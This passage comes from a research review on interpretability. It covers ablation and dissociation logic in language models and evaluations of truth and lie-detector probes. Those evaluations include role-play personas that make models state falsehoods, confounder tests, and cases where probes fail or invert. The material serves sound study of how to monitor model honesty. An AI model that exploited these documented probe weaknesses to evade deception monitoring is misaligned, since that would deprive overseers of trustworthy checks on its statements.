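Universality requires both cases to have had the same components before the damage. Two lesioned copies of one trained network meet this requirement automatically, but a researcher who extends the result to other networks has to assume universality again, as the reversed order in MiniCPM shows.

The lesion may also vary within one study. A patient has the same injury for every item on a test, but Palit and colleagues traced and ablated a different set of features for each prompt. Their averages are therefore like results from many patients with different injuries, each tested on one item.

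### Compensation

Subtractivity, the assumption that damage doesn't add or rearrange anything, is harder to defend. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that knocking out one attention layer increases the effect of another, which makes up for some of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same kind of compensation, though noisy and incomplete, after ablating single attention heads in several models. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses this compensation to find backups by removing a main circuit and looking for components that matter only once it is gone.

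Every dissociation includes a behaviour that survives the ablation. The behaviour may normally depend on the ablated part and survive only because other parts of the network compensate, so its survival is weak evidence that the intact network does not use that part for it.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the apparent compensation is already at work before the ablation. They asked four language models whether statements were true, using pairs of statements that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the signal for the verdict. The researchers set these core neurons to a series of values

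a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

where m is the average of a neuron's activations on the two statements and Δ is the difference between them. At λ = 1 the network is intact. At λ = 0 the neuron no longer distinguishes the statements, and at λ = −1 it has the value that belongs to the opposite statement. They then measured how much each of 81 later neurons and directions contributed to the correct verdict, and fitted a straight line:

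contribution = b + γλ

Suppose that b = 0.5 and γ = −1.5 for a later neuron. In the intact network it contributes −1, which counts against the correct verdict. At λ = 0 it contributes 0.5, and at λ = −1 it contributes 2. The neuron follows the same rule in all three cases, but someone who compared only the intact network with one ablation might conclude that it had taken on a new function. Ahmad and colleagues call such a neuron a counterweight.

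Of the 81 neurons and directions, 68 had slopes that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. A backup that switched on only after serious damage would have produced a bend in the response. However, Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 because their weights linked them to words for truth and falsity, so other components may behave differently. The response also levels off beyond λ = −1, where a straight line no longer fits.

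If this explanation holds more widely, ablation adds no new component, and the subtractivity assumption is safer than it seemed. But the effect of an ablation still combines the loss of the ablated part with the weakening of whatever normally counteracts it. The choice of ablation method also matters, because setting a neuron to zero, to its average or to its value on another prompt corresponds to different values of λ. Two ablations may therefore differ only in severity, which is enough to produce a within-case double dissociation (DD1).

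### Dormant pathways

An edit can also activate a route that the network does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with a network of three hidden units. In a version of the example, the input x is 1 or −1, and the network should return x. One unit, the used unit, equals x and feeds the output. An idle unit also equals x but has no connection to the output. A dormant unit is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed:

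output = used + 2 × dormant

Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches in activations from a run where it was −1. Patching the idle and dormant units together has no effect, because the idle unit is not connected and the dormant unit is 0 in both runs. The researcher can instead patch along the single direction that weights the two units equally.

| Patch | Used | Idle | Dormant | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
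| None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Used unit | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Idle and dormant units together | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Equal mixture of idle and dormant | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The last patch reverses the output without changing the unit that normally determines it. The idle unit supplies the difference between the two inputs, and the patch adds half of that difference to the dormant unit. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* recommends removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the output and patching again. Here only the dormant unit remains, and patching it changes nothing, which shows that the original effect depended on the part that was removed.

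In the example, part of a state has a larger effect than the whole. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show when this can happen. Let Δ be the difference between the two runs' activations, and split it into a patched part and a perpendicular remainder. If w gives the sensitivity of the output to each number in the activation, then for small changes

w · Δ = w · Δ(part) + w · Δ(rest)

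Patching one direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole activation only if the rest of the activation changes the output in the opposite direction. In the table, patching along the mixture changes the output by −2, and patching along the perpendicular direction would change it by +2, so patching both has no effect.

Researchers who search for directions with large effects will tend to find such cases. A common method, distributed alignment search, trains a direction so that patching in another input's value along it makes the model give that input's answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz used it on Qwen2.5-0.5B's judgments of film reviews, at the last state before the output. Patching along the learned direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole state did. Across fourteen models, training the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole state removed most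 of the excess, so the excess must have come largely from the original training objective.

Researchers dispute whether dormant pathways explain a well-known case in a real language model. The rule about parts and wholes provides a check either way. If intervening on a learned direction changes a behaviour far more than intervening on the whole state does, the size of the effect is better evidence about the search that found the direction than about the network.

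### Choosing the lesion

If small edits may point in any direction, an experimenter who searches for a lesion that dissociates two behaviours will almost always find one.

The gradient of a behaviour records how fast its score changes as each number in the activation changes. For a small edit δ, the change in the score is approximately the dot product of the gradient and δ. Two behaviours can therefore be pulled apart by the same algebra as two probes. Let a and b be the gradients of behaviours I and II, each scaled to length 1, and let c be the cosine of the angle between them. For a small number ε, consider the edits

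δ₁ = −ε(a − cb)

δ₂ = −ε(b − ca)

As with the probes, the first edit lowers behaviour I by ε(1 − c²) and leaves behaviour II unchanged, while the second lowers behaviour II by the same amount and leaves behaviour I unchanged. The two edits together produce a between-case double dissociation (DD2) whenever the gradients are not parallel. When c = 0.8, the gradients are only about 37 degrees apart, but each edit still lowers its target behaviour by 0.36ε.

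In a space with thousands of dimensions, the gradients of two behaviours are almost never exactly parallel. The existence of a pair of edits that dissociates the behaviours therefore reveals hardly anything about how the network is organised. Testing the edits on new prompts guards against lesions that fit the noise in one sample, but does not solve this problem, because the average gradients will usually not be parallel either.

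A double dissociation is stronger evidence against a shared mechanism if researchers chose the lesions without regard to their effects on either behaviour. Damage to a mechanism that both behaviours share should then usually harm both, so a clean double dissociation would be surprising.

### Features that feed the probe or the output

The toxicity ablations by Palit and colleagues produced the clearest double dissociation in a language model. Their August 2026 study also tested three other concepts and ablated the shared features, which appear in both the graph traced from the probe and the graph traced from the output. Each cell in the table gives the average probe score for Gemma-2-2B, followed by the share of prompts on which the next token changed.

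| Concept | Intact | Without probe-only features | Without output-only features | Without shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3; 0% | 101.8; 100% | 36.5; 38% |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1; 0% | 28.7; 100% | 0.6; 30% |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4; 0% | −20.9; 92% | −11.2; 17% |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8; 25% | 41.8; 100% | 2.9; 67% |

For toxicity and sentiment, intervening on the probe-only features makes the probe score collapse but leaves every next token unchanged. These features clearly drive the probe, and the model does not need them to choose this token. They may still affect later tokens or the probabilities of lower-ranked tokens. The result is good evidence that a probe can rely on information the model is not using for its current output.

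This dissociation is weaker evidence for the paper's conclusion that "knowing and saying" use separate circuits, because a thoroughly shared system could produce the same pattern. The researchers selected the features by their estimated contributions to the two outcomes they later measured. A feature that appears only in the probe's graph has, by this estimate, a large effect on the probe and little effect on the token. Ablating many such features is much like applying δ₁, and ablating the output-only features is like applying δ₂. The estimates treat parts of the network as linear, so they could have been inaccurate, and the experiment confirms that they were accurate.

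The order of the layers may also have guaranteed part of the result. Information moves only forward through the layers, so an output-only feature in a layer after the probe cannot affect the probe's score.

For toxicity, there were about 166 shared features per prompt, compared with about 190 probe-only and 347 output-only features. Removing the shared features lowered the probe score more than removing the probe-only ones did, and it also changed the next token on 38% of prompts. This does not show that the model uses its representation of toxicity, because the shared features may have other functions too.

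Truthfulness shows the least clear dissociation between probe and output. Removing the probe-only features changed a quarter of the next tokens, even though the tracing had not included these features in the output's graph. Removing the shared features cut the probe score by 93% and changed two-thirds of the tokens. The truth probe and the model's output therefore both depend heavily on the shared features, but these might represent truth or something that accompanies it. The smaller Llama-3.2-1B adds little evidence, because its truth probe was only 55% accurate at the chosen layer and removing the probe-only features barely changed the probe's score.

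### Rotating and rescaling activations

A study from February 2026, *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, avoids choosing lesions by their outcomes. It either rotated each activation in a random direction without changing its length, or rescaled it without changing its direction. The two kinds of edit moved the activation equally far. To move an activation of length ‖h‖ by a distance d, the rescaling multiplies it by 1 ± d/‖h‖, while the rotation turns it through an angle θ such that

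cos θ = 1 − d² / (2‖h‖²)

The researchers applied these edits in layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M. They measured the model's loss on ordinary text, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to the actual next tokens. They also measured how often the model gave a sentence with correct subject-verb agreement a higher probability than one with incorrect agreement.

| Edit | Distance | Rise in loss | Agreement accuracy (%) |
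|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 89.5 |
| Rescaling | 5 | 0.70 | 69.1 |
| Rescaling | 10 | 3.26 | 56.0 |
| Rescaling | 15 | 4.60 | 53.5 |
| Rotation | 5 | 3.76 | 87.9 |
| Rotation | 10 | 7.06 | 77.1 |
| Rotation | 15 | 7.72 | 67.4 |

At a distance of 5, the rescaled model predicts text better than the rotated one, but the rotated model does better on agreement. This pattern is DD2, which compares the models separately on loss and on accuracy, so the two measures do not need a common scale.

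DD1 does need a common scale, because it holds only if rescaling damages agreement more than it damages prediction. A rise of 0.70 in loss and a fall of 20.4 percentage points in agreement accuracy are not directly comparable. One could divide the rise in loss by the largest rise in the study, 7.75, and the fall in accuracy by the gap between intact accuracy and guessing, 39.5 points. Rescaling by 5 then does 9% of the maximum damage to prediction and 52% to agreement, while rotation does 48% and 4%. DD1 holds on this scale, but the choice of scale is arbitrary.

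Edits of equal distance may not be equally severe. By the last layer, a rotation of 5 had grown into a displacement of 124, while a rescaling of 5 had grown to only 39. This is a serious objection to comparing the edits on loss alone, but it does not explain the crossing, because no two severities of one kind of damage can produce DD2 if more damage never helps. The wider set of results is also convincing evidence that more than one quantity varies. Rescaling by 10 and rotating by 5 raise the loss by similar amounts, yet accuracy is 56.0% after one and 87.9% after the other. On a state trace, the two kinds of edit form separate curves.

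The dissociation does not make direction and length separate modules, since every activation has both. The loss and the agreement test may not measure separate abilities either. The agreement test compares the probabilities of two nearly identical sentences, so damage that lowers both equally raises the loss without changing which sentence is more probable. Rotation may do mostly this kind of damage.

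The paper's second double dissociation depends on its units. The researchers restored the intact outputs of either the attention layers or the steps that normalise activations, then measured how much of the extra loss disappeared.

| Damage | Recovered by restoring attention | Recovered by restoring normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 1.03 (28.4%) | 0.49 (13.7%) |
| Rescaling | 0.10 (15.2%) | 0.20 (29.9%) |

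When recovery is measured as a percentage of the damage, attention repair helps more after rotation and normalisation repair helps more after rescaling, which is DD2. When recovery is measured in units of loss, both repairs recover more after rotation, so DD2 disappears. The results differ because the percentages are calculated from different amounts of damage. Only DD1 appears in both measures, and DD1 is the pattern that a single resource can produce.

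The results also differ between models. In OPT-1.3B, restoring attention undid a larger share of the damage from rescaling than from rotation. In TinyLlama-1.1B, small rescalings raised the loss about five times as much as small rotations, the opposite of the result in Pythia. The paper suggests that the type of normalisation may be responsible.

### Overlap between circuits

A researcher can find the parts of a network that each task needs and see how many the tasks share, instead of looking for impaired and spared abilities. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) does this for ten main tasks in five models. Five tasks are formal and test grammar, word forms or word meanings, such as continuing "The keys on the cabinet" with "are". The other five are functional, such as naming a country's capital. For each task,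 the paper identifies a circuit, a small set of connections that preserves at least 85% of performance when every other connection carries activations from a different input.

Formal and functional circuits shared few connections, with a median overlap of 0.11 (the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either). Overlap was also low within each group, with a median of 0.15 between two formal circuits and 0.11 between two functional ones. Nearly any two tasks would seem separate by this measure, so the low overlap between formal and functional circuits is not by itself evidence of a dissociation between language and thought.

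A second measure gave more support to the distinction. The researchers ran each circuit on the other tasks and calculated

faithfulness = (circuit's score − corrupted score) / (full model's score − corrupted score)

where the corrupted score comes from replacing all the activations. The median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones, but only 0.01 and 0.05 across the boundary, depending on which kind of circuit the researchers ran on which kind of task. Formal tasks also clustered together. Even so, a typical formal circuit recovered only about a tenth of the performance on another formal task, so this is a difference in degree.

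The method of ablation also matters. Hanna and colleagues criticise earlier work for setting supposed language neurons to zero. Some neurons have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer. A search for neurons that respond differently to sentences and lists of non-words is likely to select these large-activation neurons, and zeroing them can damage almost any ability.

### Shared heads in simulated aphasias

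The October 2026 searches for aphasia-like lesions in *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* show how easily attention heads can look specialised because of how they were selected. Each time a search removed heads, a text classifier scored the model's retelling of Cinderella or its instructions for making a sandwich. The search removed more heads until the classifier gave the target type of aphasia a probability above 0.5, then restored any head whose removal was not needed for that result.

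The search succeeded in 32 of 44 attempts. The Broca and Wernicke lesions for the same model and task shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion, whereas they would have shared few heads if the two kinds of aphasia came from separate sets. Across 13 such pairs, the number of shared heads was three times that expected by chance. When removing a single head made text more Broca-like, it usually made the text more Wernicke-like as well, with a median rank correlation of 0.93.

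The lesions damaged the models' language on other prompts, but they produced the intended type of aphasia in only 1 of 184 scored answers. This would be expected if the search had found general damage that happened to give the right symptoms on one prompt. Steering the same models worked better, with the classifier recognising the intended type in 67 of 153 answers to new prompts, although the Broca and Wernicke directions were also very similar.

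Reversing a lesion is no better evidence of a specific mechanism. Removing the matching aphasia direction from the activations eliminated the target symptoms in 53 of 54 lesioned models, but 52 of them then produced scrambled text. Removing a random direction eliminated the symptoms almost as often, in 50 or 51 cases, and without this control the first result could have been mistaken for a cure.

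### One pass in 300

Even if no one tailors a lesion to an outcome, a large enough set of tests will usually contain a dissociation. If each of n independent tests has a probability α of passing by chance, the probability of at least one false pass is

1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

With α = 0.05, this is 64% for 20 tests and almost 100% for 300, where one would expect about 15 false passes.

*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) reports how many double-dissociation tests it ran, and one of the 300 passed. The study used language models' activations to predict brain recordings from people listening to speech or watching films. It then removed information about one aspect of language, such as how predictable a word is or where a clause ends, and checked whether predictions of the matching brain responses worsened most.

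Jia did not accept that result, because the model features involved had not outperformed controls such as random features and features shifted in time. Chance could easily explain a single pass. The study is not a full lesion experiment, because the edits changed the features used for prediction and not the running language model. But studies that scan many layers, heads and pairs of tasks can also produce passes by chance.

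### Controls for a lesion study

The following controls address these problems:

1. Choose each lesion without consulting either of the outcomes, then keep it fixed across new prompts and new tasks.
2. Make many random lesions of the same size in the same layers, and compare targeted lesions with random ones that cause as much general damage.
3. Test several strengths of each lesion and plot the two scores against each other, since DD1 at one strength may reflect severity alone.
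4. Use graded measures, such as changes in log-probability, alongside counts of changed answers, and check whether a crossing survives in both raw units and percentages.
5. Repeat the ablation with later components held at their intact values, and with likely backups removed, to see whether compensation spared a behaviour.
6. Compare the effect of patching a learned direction with that of patching the whole state at the same place.
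7. Measure the dissociation between two tasks of the same kind, or two probes for the same concept, as a baseline.
8. Report every layer, lesion and pair of tasks tried, correct for their number, and repeat the successful test on fresh data and in another model.

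## Truth probes tested against concepts that usually go with truth

An intervention can show that a network depends on a direction, but not that the direction represents truth rather than a concept that usually accompanies it. To tell the two apart, researchers need a confounder test, which is a dataset where the two concepts take opposite values. Since 2023 they have built such tests for negation, how likely a sentence is, what a character believes, and obedience to instructions.

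### Negation

The first truth probes failed on negated statements. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) used LLaMA-30B to rebuild probes designed by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell. These small neural networks classified ordinary statements about cities, animals and other subjects well, but five of six did worse than chance on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding negated statements about companies to the training data still left them weak on negated scientific facts. The paper also tested a method that needs no truth labels and looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite scores. Its accuracy was between 50% and 57%.

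Marks and Tegmark (2023) suggested in *The Geometry of Truth* that truth probes might instead detect how closely the terms in a sentence are associated. Close association, such as that between "Beijing" and "China", goes with truth in plain sentences but with falsehood in negated ones. If probes do detect association, training them on both kinds of sentence should make them rely on it less, and in Marks and Tegmark's experiments this training did improve generalization.

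A similar reversal was found with numbers. In LLaMA-2-13B, the true and false versions of "x is larger than y" lay in the opposite order to those of "x is smaller than y" along a shared axis. In the 70B model, they lay in the same order. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the published probes with a classifier that sees only the wording. When trained on "larger" sentences and tested on "smaller" ones, the wording classifier had an accuracy of 0.00, the 13B probe 0.07 and the 70B probe 0.55. The 13B probe may therefore have learned little more than which number words come first in true sentences. But after training on both kinds of comparison, both probes classified Spanish translations with an accuracy of 0.97, compared with 0.49 for the wording classifier.

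In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that truth occupies two dimensions. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. In simplified form, an activation is

h = μ + τ·g + τp·q + noise

where g is a general truth direction and q is a direction whose meaning flips under negation. For the sentences about cities, the product τp is 1 exactly when the city and the country match. The second direction therefore carries the match between city and country, which is the rival that early-layer probes seem to follow.

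This model predicts when a probe will invert. On plain sentences, true and false activations differ along g + q, and on negated ones along g − q. Suppose a probe trained on plain sentences has the direction g + q. On negated sentences, the gap between its scores for true and false is then proportional to

(g + q) · (g − q) = ‖g‖² − ‖q‖²

The probe works if g is longer than q and inverts if q is longer. A probe trained on both kinds of sentence can find g. *Truth is Universal* reports that the resulting classifier is 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% accurate on more complex lies.

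Bürger and colleagues analysed one layer, layer 12. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation each of the two directions explains at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, the direction that flips under negation explained about 0.38 and the general one about 0.10, so a probe trained on plain sentences should invert, as it did in layers 4 to 10. At layer 12, each explained about 0.33. By the middle layers the general direction dominated, which explains why probes recovered there. The two-dimensional structure looks like a stage in the network's processing. The failures that Levinstein and Herrmann found showed that particular probes did not read truth, but a probe at another layer might have done better.

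### Likelihood

Language models learn to predict text, so a supposed truth direction might only track how probable a sentence is. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the log-probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to it. The correlation was 0.85 for plain sentences about cities and 0.95 for plain sentences about Spanish translations, but −0.63 and −0.89 for the negated versions, because the model assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that ranks both plain and negated sentences correctly therefore can't be measuring likelihood alone.

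They also trained probes directly on likelihood, using 10,000 pieces of text that stated no facts and ended with either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. The probes were accurate on plain translations, where probability and truth nearly coincide, but did worse than chance on datasets where the two are negatively correlated.

Steering separated truth from likelihood less clearly. Marks and Tegmark asked the model to label plain Spanish translations as true or false, and added a probe's direction to its activations while it read false ones. They scored the effect from 0, for no change, to 1, for labelling the false statements true as confidently as it labelled true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from plain city sentences scored 0.77 and the direction from plain and negated ones scored 0.85, but the likelihood direction also scored 0.70. They suggest that the 0.95 correlation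 between truth and likelihood in these translations may explain the likelihood direction's score. Negated translations would have been a better test, because steering towards "likely" should not then also steer towards "true".

The connection between truth and likelihood may not be an accident of the datasets. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on artificial text in which true statements appear with other true statements and false ones with false ones. The network first memorised individual facts. Much later it learned to separate true from false statements along a direction, which improved its predictions of what came next. They found a corresponding pattern in pretrained models. A model trained only to predict text could therefore benefit from representing truth. But the direction might instead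 represent the reliability of the source, since a false statement helps such a network identify what kind of text it is reading.

### Fifteen personas who deny the facts

Role-play separates truth from several concepts that usually go with it at once. A model playing a flat-earther says something false, but it follows its instructions, agrees with its character and gives a likely answer for that context. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) used role-play to test eight earlier probes for truth, lies or deception, one of them in two versions.

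Their September 2026 study defines a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's default belief, meaning the answer it consistently gives as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. To check for this belief, the researchers sampled five answers to each question and discarded questions that the assistant got wrong. Under this definition, the flat-earther's answer is a lie even though it is sincere within the role. The researchers chose the definition for safety reasons, because a user who reads the false answer is equally misinformed whatever produced it.

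The 15 personas include five kinds of people who exist today, such as astrologers, five from fiction, such as a Party member from *1984*, and five from history, such as a Ptolemaic astronomer. Each prompt describes the character ("You are a staunch flat-earther") without specifying any answers. Claude Opus 4.8 helped write and refine the questions, Llama 3.3 70B judged whether the two answers clearly disagreed, and one of the researchers checked every question that remained. This left 1,486 yes-or-no questions. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered every question once as an assistant and once in character, for a total of 8,916 responses.

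In the first condition, each answer follows the prompt that produced it, so every true answer follows the assistant's prompt and every false answer follows a persona's. The prompt therefore perfectly predicts whether an answer is true. The second condition, shared-persona prefill, removes this cue by putting both answers after the persona's prompt, as though the model had given them there. The astronomer's prompt, for example, now precedes both "the Earth goes round the Sun" and its denial, so it no longer predicts which is true. But the true answer is now less likely than the false one, and it is contrary to the instruction to play the persona.

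### Three confounder tests

To find out which of these companions matters, von Klinski and colleagues built a separate test for each.

| Rival | Set-up | True answer | False answer | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | A quiz whose scoring rewards wrong answers, with mostly wrong answers in earlier rounds | Unlikely | Likely | 200 |
| Persona belief | The model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13 but may or may not say so | 42 | 13 | 200 |
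| Compliance | The model must answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets | (13) | [11] | 400 |

In the likelihood test, the researchers confirmed that the model gave the false answer a higher probability every time. The compliance test sometimes changes the required brackets to parentheses, so a probe can't succeed by preferring one kind of bracket. The persona-belief test doesn't instruct the model to express Nora's view, which separates agreement with a character from obedience.

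The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. It lists five of the earlier probes by their training data, followed by the researchers' new probe.

| Training data | Own prompt | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statements, plain and negated, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Role-play scenarios with a motive to deceive or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
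| Facts after instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" after an honest or deceptive reply | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the system prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Simple statements plus instruction-conflicting answers (new) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

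Most of the earlier probes look adequate when each answer follows its own prompt. With a shared persona, the AUROC of the "Did you lie?" probe falls from 0.901 to 0.328. On compliance, every earlier probe but one scores below 0.5. The exception reaches 0.956 and uses a direction derived from the model's "yes" and "no" answers to a single question about whether it is being deceptive. The same probe scores 0.196 on the personas' own answers and 0.000 on persona belief, so its high compliance score is not a success.

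Placing answers in a context where the model did not write them might itself make a probe perform worse. As a control, the researchers put both answers after the assistant's prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe then reached 0.991, and seven of the nine earlier probes did better than they had with a shared persona. The persona's prompt must therefore account for much of the failure.

The new probe is trained on the same simple statements as the probe in the first row, plus questions with a forced answer. For example, the system prompt tells the model always to answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data includes both answers and labels "Yes" as honest. On these items, the model assigns the false answer a probability above 99%, so the true answer both violates the instruction and is unlikely. Jayabahu's mixed fitting uses the same remedy.

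The addition raised the AUROC for compliance from 0.105 to 1.000. Von Klinski and colleagues say this was to be expected, because they designed the training data to remove these confounders. The increases from 0.885 to 0.976 with a shared persona and from 0.791 to 1.000 on persona belief are more informative, because the training data contained no personas. A version without the questions about chemical symbols did just as well, so the extra subject does not explain the improvement.

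The same training data can produce very different probes in different models, so each model's probe has to be tested separately. The chat-format probe in the first row scored 0.791 on persona belief in Llama, 0.000 in Gemma 3 and 1.000 in Gemma 4. The probe trained on contradictions of the system prompt scored 0.032 on compliance in Llama and 0.989 in Gemma 3.

### No single scale of probe quality

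If the probes differed only in how well they detect truth, a better probe would never do worse on any test. Two rows of the table contradict this:

| Probe | Likelihood | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Simple statements in chat format | 1.000 | 0.105 |
| Role-play scenarios | 0.720 | 0.393 |

The first probe is better on likelihood and the second on compliance, so no single scale of quality can order them. If the answers are independent, the standard errors are about 0.04 or less, too small to explain differences of 0.28 and 0.29. The new probe beats the role-play probe on both, so the three probes together form a reversed association. This also rules out a scale on which better probes do better on likelihood and worse on compliance.

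The comparison uses different probes on the same network. The crossing shows that the probes' scores depend on at least two things, in different proportions. Neither has to be truth, because probes that all failed to detect truth could produce the same crossing if they responded unequally to several concepts that usually go with it. The result also doesn't show that Llama represents likelihood and compliance by separate mechanisms.

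Averaging the test scores would hide the most useful information. For example, someone monitoring a model that follows harmful instructions should avoid the chat-format probe, despite its perfect score on the likelihood test.

### Historical beliefs

Another way to separate truth from a persona's beliefs is to keep truth fixed and vary what the persona would believe. The June 2026 study *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* compares statements that are false today but that Charles Darwin would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", with false statements he would have rejected. A probe that detects only truth should score both kinds alike, while one that tracks the persona's beliefs should score the first kind as true.

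The study induced 15 historical personas in Llama 3.3 70B and used probes trained on Marks and Tegmark's statements. Persona prompts lowered probe scores overall, but for all 15 personas, scores fell less for the persona's own false beliefs than for other falsehoods. The persona therefore affected the scores, but not enough to make its beliefs score as true.

To compare different kinds of training, the study rescaled the scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. It also challenged the models on false claims and recorded how often the models defended those claims.

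| Training | Rise in probe score | Defended when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% |
| Open Character Training, a longer procedure based on a written description of the character | 0.12 | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment, in which narrow harmful training causes broad misbehaviour | 0.28 | 56% |

The models in the last two rows also rank in opposite orders on the two measures. Character training made the model defend falsehoods slightly more often than emergent misalignment did, but emergent misalignment raised the probe score more than twice as much. However, the first two rows use false beliefs from a persona's era, while the score in the last row comes from falsehoods such as denials of historical atrocities. A fair test of the ranking would use the same statements for all three models.

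The probe seems to detect something besides truth. After the model was trained on answers in character, the era's false beliefs scored 0.43 on average, only 0.05 higher than before. Their score before training was therefore about 0.38, well above that of ordinary falsehoods. Old theories may sound plausible, or the model may have read many texts that assert them.

The June study's main finding, that role-play leaves truth scores mostly unchanged, need not conflict with the failures that von Klinski and colleagues report, because the two studies test probes differently. In the June study, the statements appeared in the user's turn, so they were not answers that could obey or disobey the persona's prompt, and compliance could hardly have distorted the probe's scores. Von Klinski and colleagues object that this design leaves it unclear whether the model itself would have made those statements.

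The layer and token at which a probe is read also affect its score. In the June study, probes trained on plain text were at chance on chat-formatted statements in layers 24 to 30 of Llama but had an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56. Von Klinski and colleagues read their plain-text probe at layer 18, where it scored 0.607 with a shared persona. Reading it at the token that ends the model's turn, instead of the last token of the statement, raised the score to 0.898. Much of that probe's weakness therefore came from where they read it, not from role-play.

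### Statements that are neither true nor false

A truth probe with two outputs labels every statement true or false, including statements that are neither. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) used two kinds of such statements in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. Fictional statements are about invented things that probably appear in the model's training data, as in "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". Synthetic statements use made-up names, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates".

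They tested 21 models on cities, medicines and word meanings. First they trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else. They then relabeled one group of fictional or synthetic statements as true, trained the probe again, and counted how many real truths it no longer accepted:

retraction rate = truths accepted before but not after / truths accepted before

The rates stayed below 0.02 for cities, 0.04 for medicines and 0.08 for word meanings. In a parallel experiment on the models' answers, the researchers put 100 fictional or synthetic statements before a true one and asked the models whether that last statement was true, false or neither. For cities, the median retraction rate was 0.51 or 0.53 after synthetic statements, depending on how the researchers had generated them, and 0.27 after fictional ones.

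The two experiments changed different things, so they don't establish that a model's internal representation of truth is stable while its answers waver. Retraining the probe changed only the labels, not the activations, whereas the 100 statements changed what the model read. The retraction rate also counts only real truths, so the rate could be low because the probe failed to learn the new labels. A direct comparison would apply the original probe, without retraining, to the activations that follow the 100 statements.

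The study does identify familiarity as another concept that usually goes with truth. Judged by the probability the models gave to the key words, true statements were the most familiar, followed by false, fictional and synthetic ones. A probe that measured familiarity would therefore tend to rank true statements above false ones, but could fail on a very familiar false claim. Fiction was also the hardest case for the new probe of von Klinski and colleagues. Among Llama personas with a shared prompt, the probe scored lowest, at 0.892, on a wizard from the Harry Potter books. On the same persona in Gemma 3, it scored only 0.693. The researchers suggest that well-documented fictional worlds may be entangled with real facts inside the model.

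### What elimination can establish

Each confounder test removes one explanation of a probe's success, namely that the probe reads only the rival. Passing doesn't show that the probe ignores the rival. Suppose a probe's score is

score = a·truth + b·likelihood + c·belief + d·compliance

where each concept is 1 or −1, and "belief" means agreement with the persona. If a test sets truth against likelihood and holds the rest constant, true answers score above false ones by 2(a − b). The probe passes whenever a is greater than b. With little noise, its AUROC could be 1.000 even if b were nearly as large as a.

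Rivals that are individually too weak to cause a failure can therefore cause one together. Let a = 1 and b = c = d = 0.4. In each separate test, true answers score higher by 2(1 − 0.4) = 1.2. With a shared persona, all three rivals oppose truth at once, and the difference becomes

2(1 − 0.4 − 0.4 − 0.4) = −0.4

The probe passes every test and then ranks the answers backwards.

Something like this happened in Gemma 4, where the "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.000 on likelihood, 1.000 on persona belief and 0.990 on compliance. It also scored 1.000 when each answer followed its own prompt, but 0.171 with a shared persona. Von Klinski and colleagues infer that other confounders remain to be found. That may be right, but the known confounders could also explain the low score if their effects add up.

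A third explanation is possible because this probe reads the activation at the model's answer to a question about whether it has just lied. A model in character as a flat-earther would presumably deny lying after calling the Earth flat, and might admit to lying after calling it round. The test with Nora might miss this effect, because a sentence about one private belief creates a much weaker persona than a character the model fully adopts.

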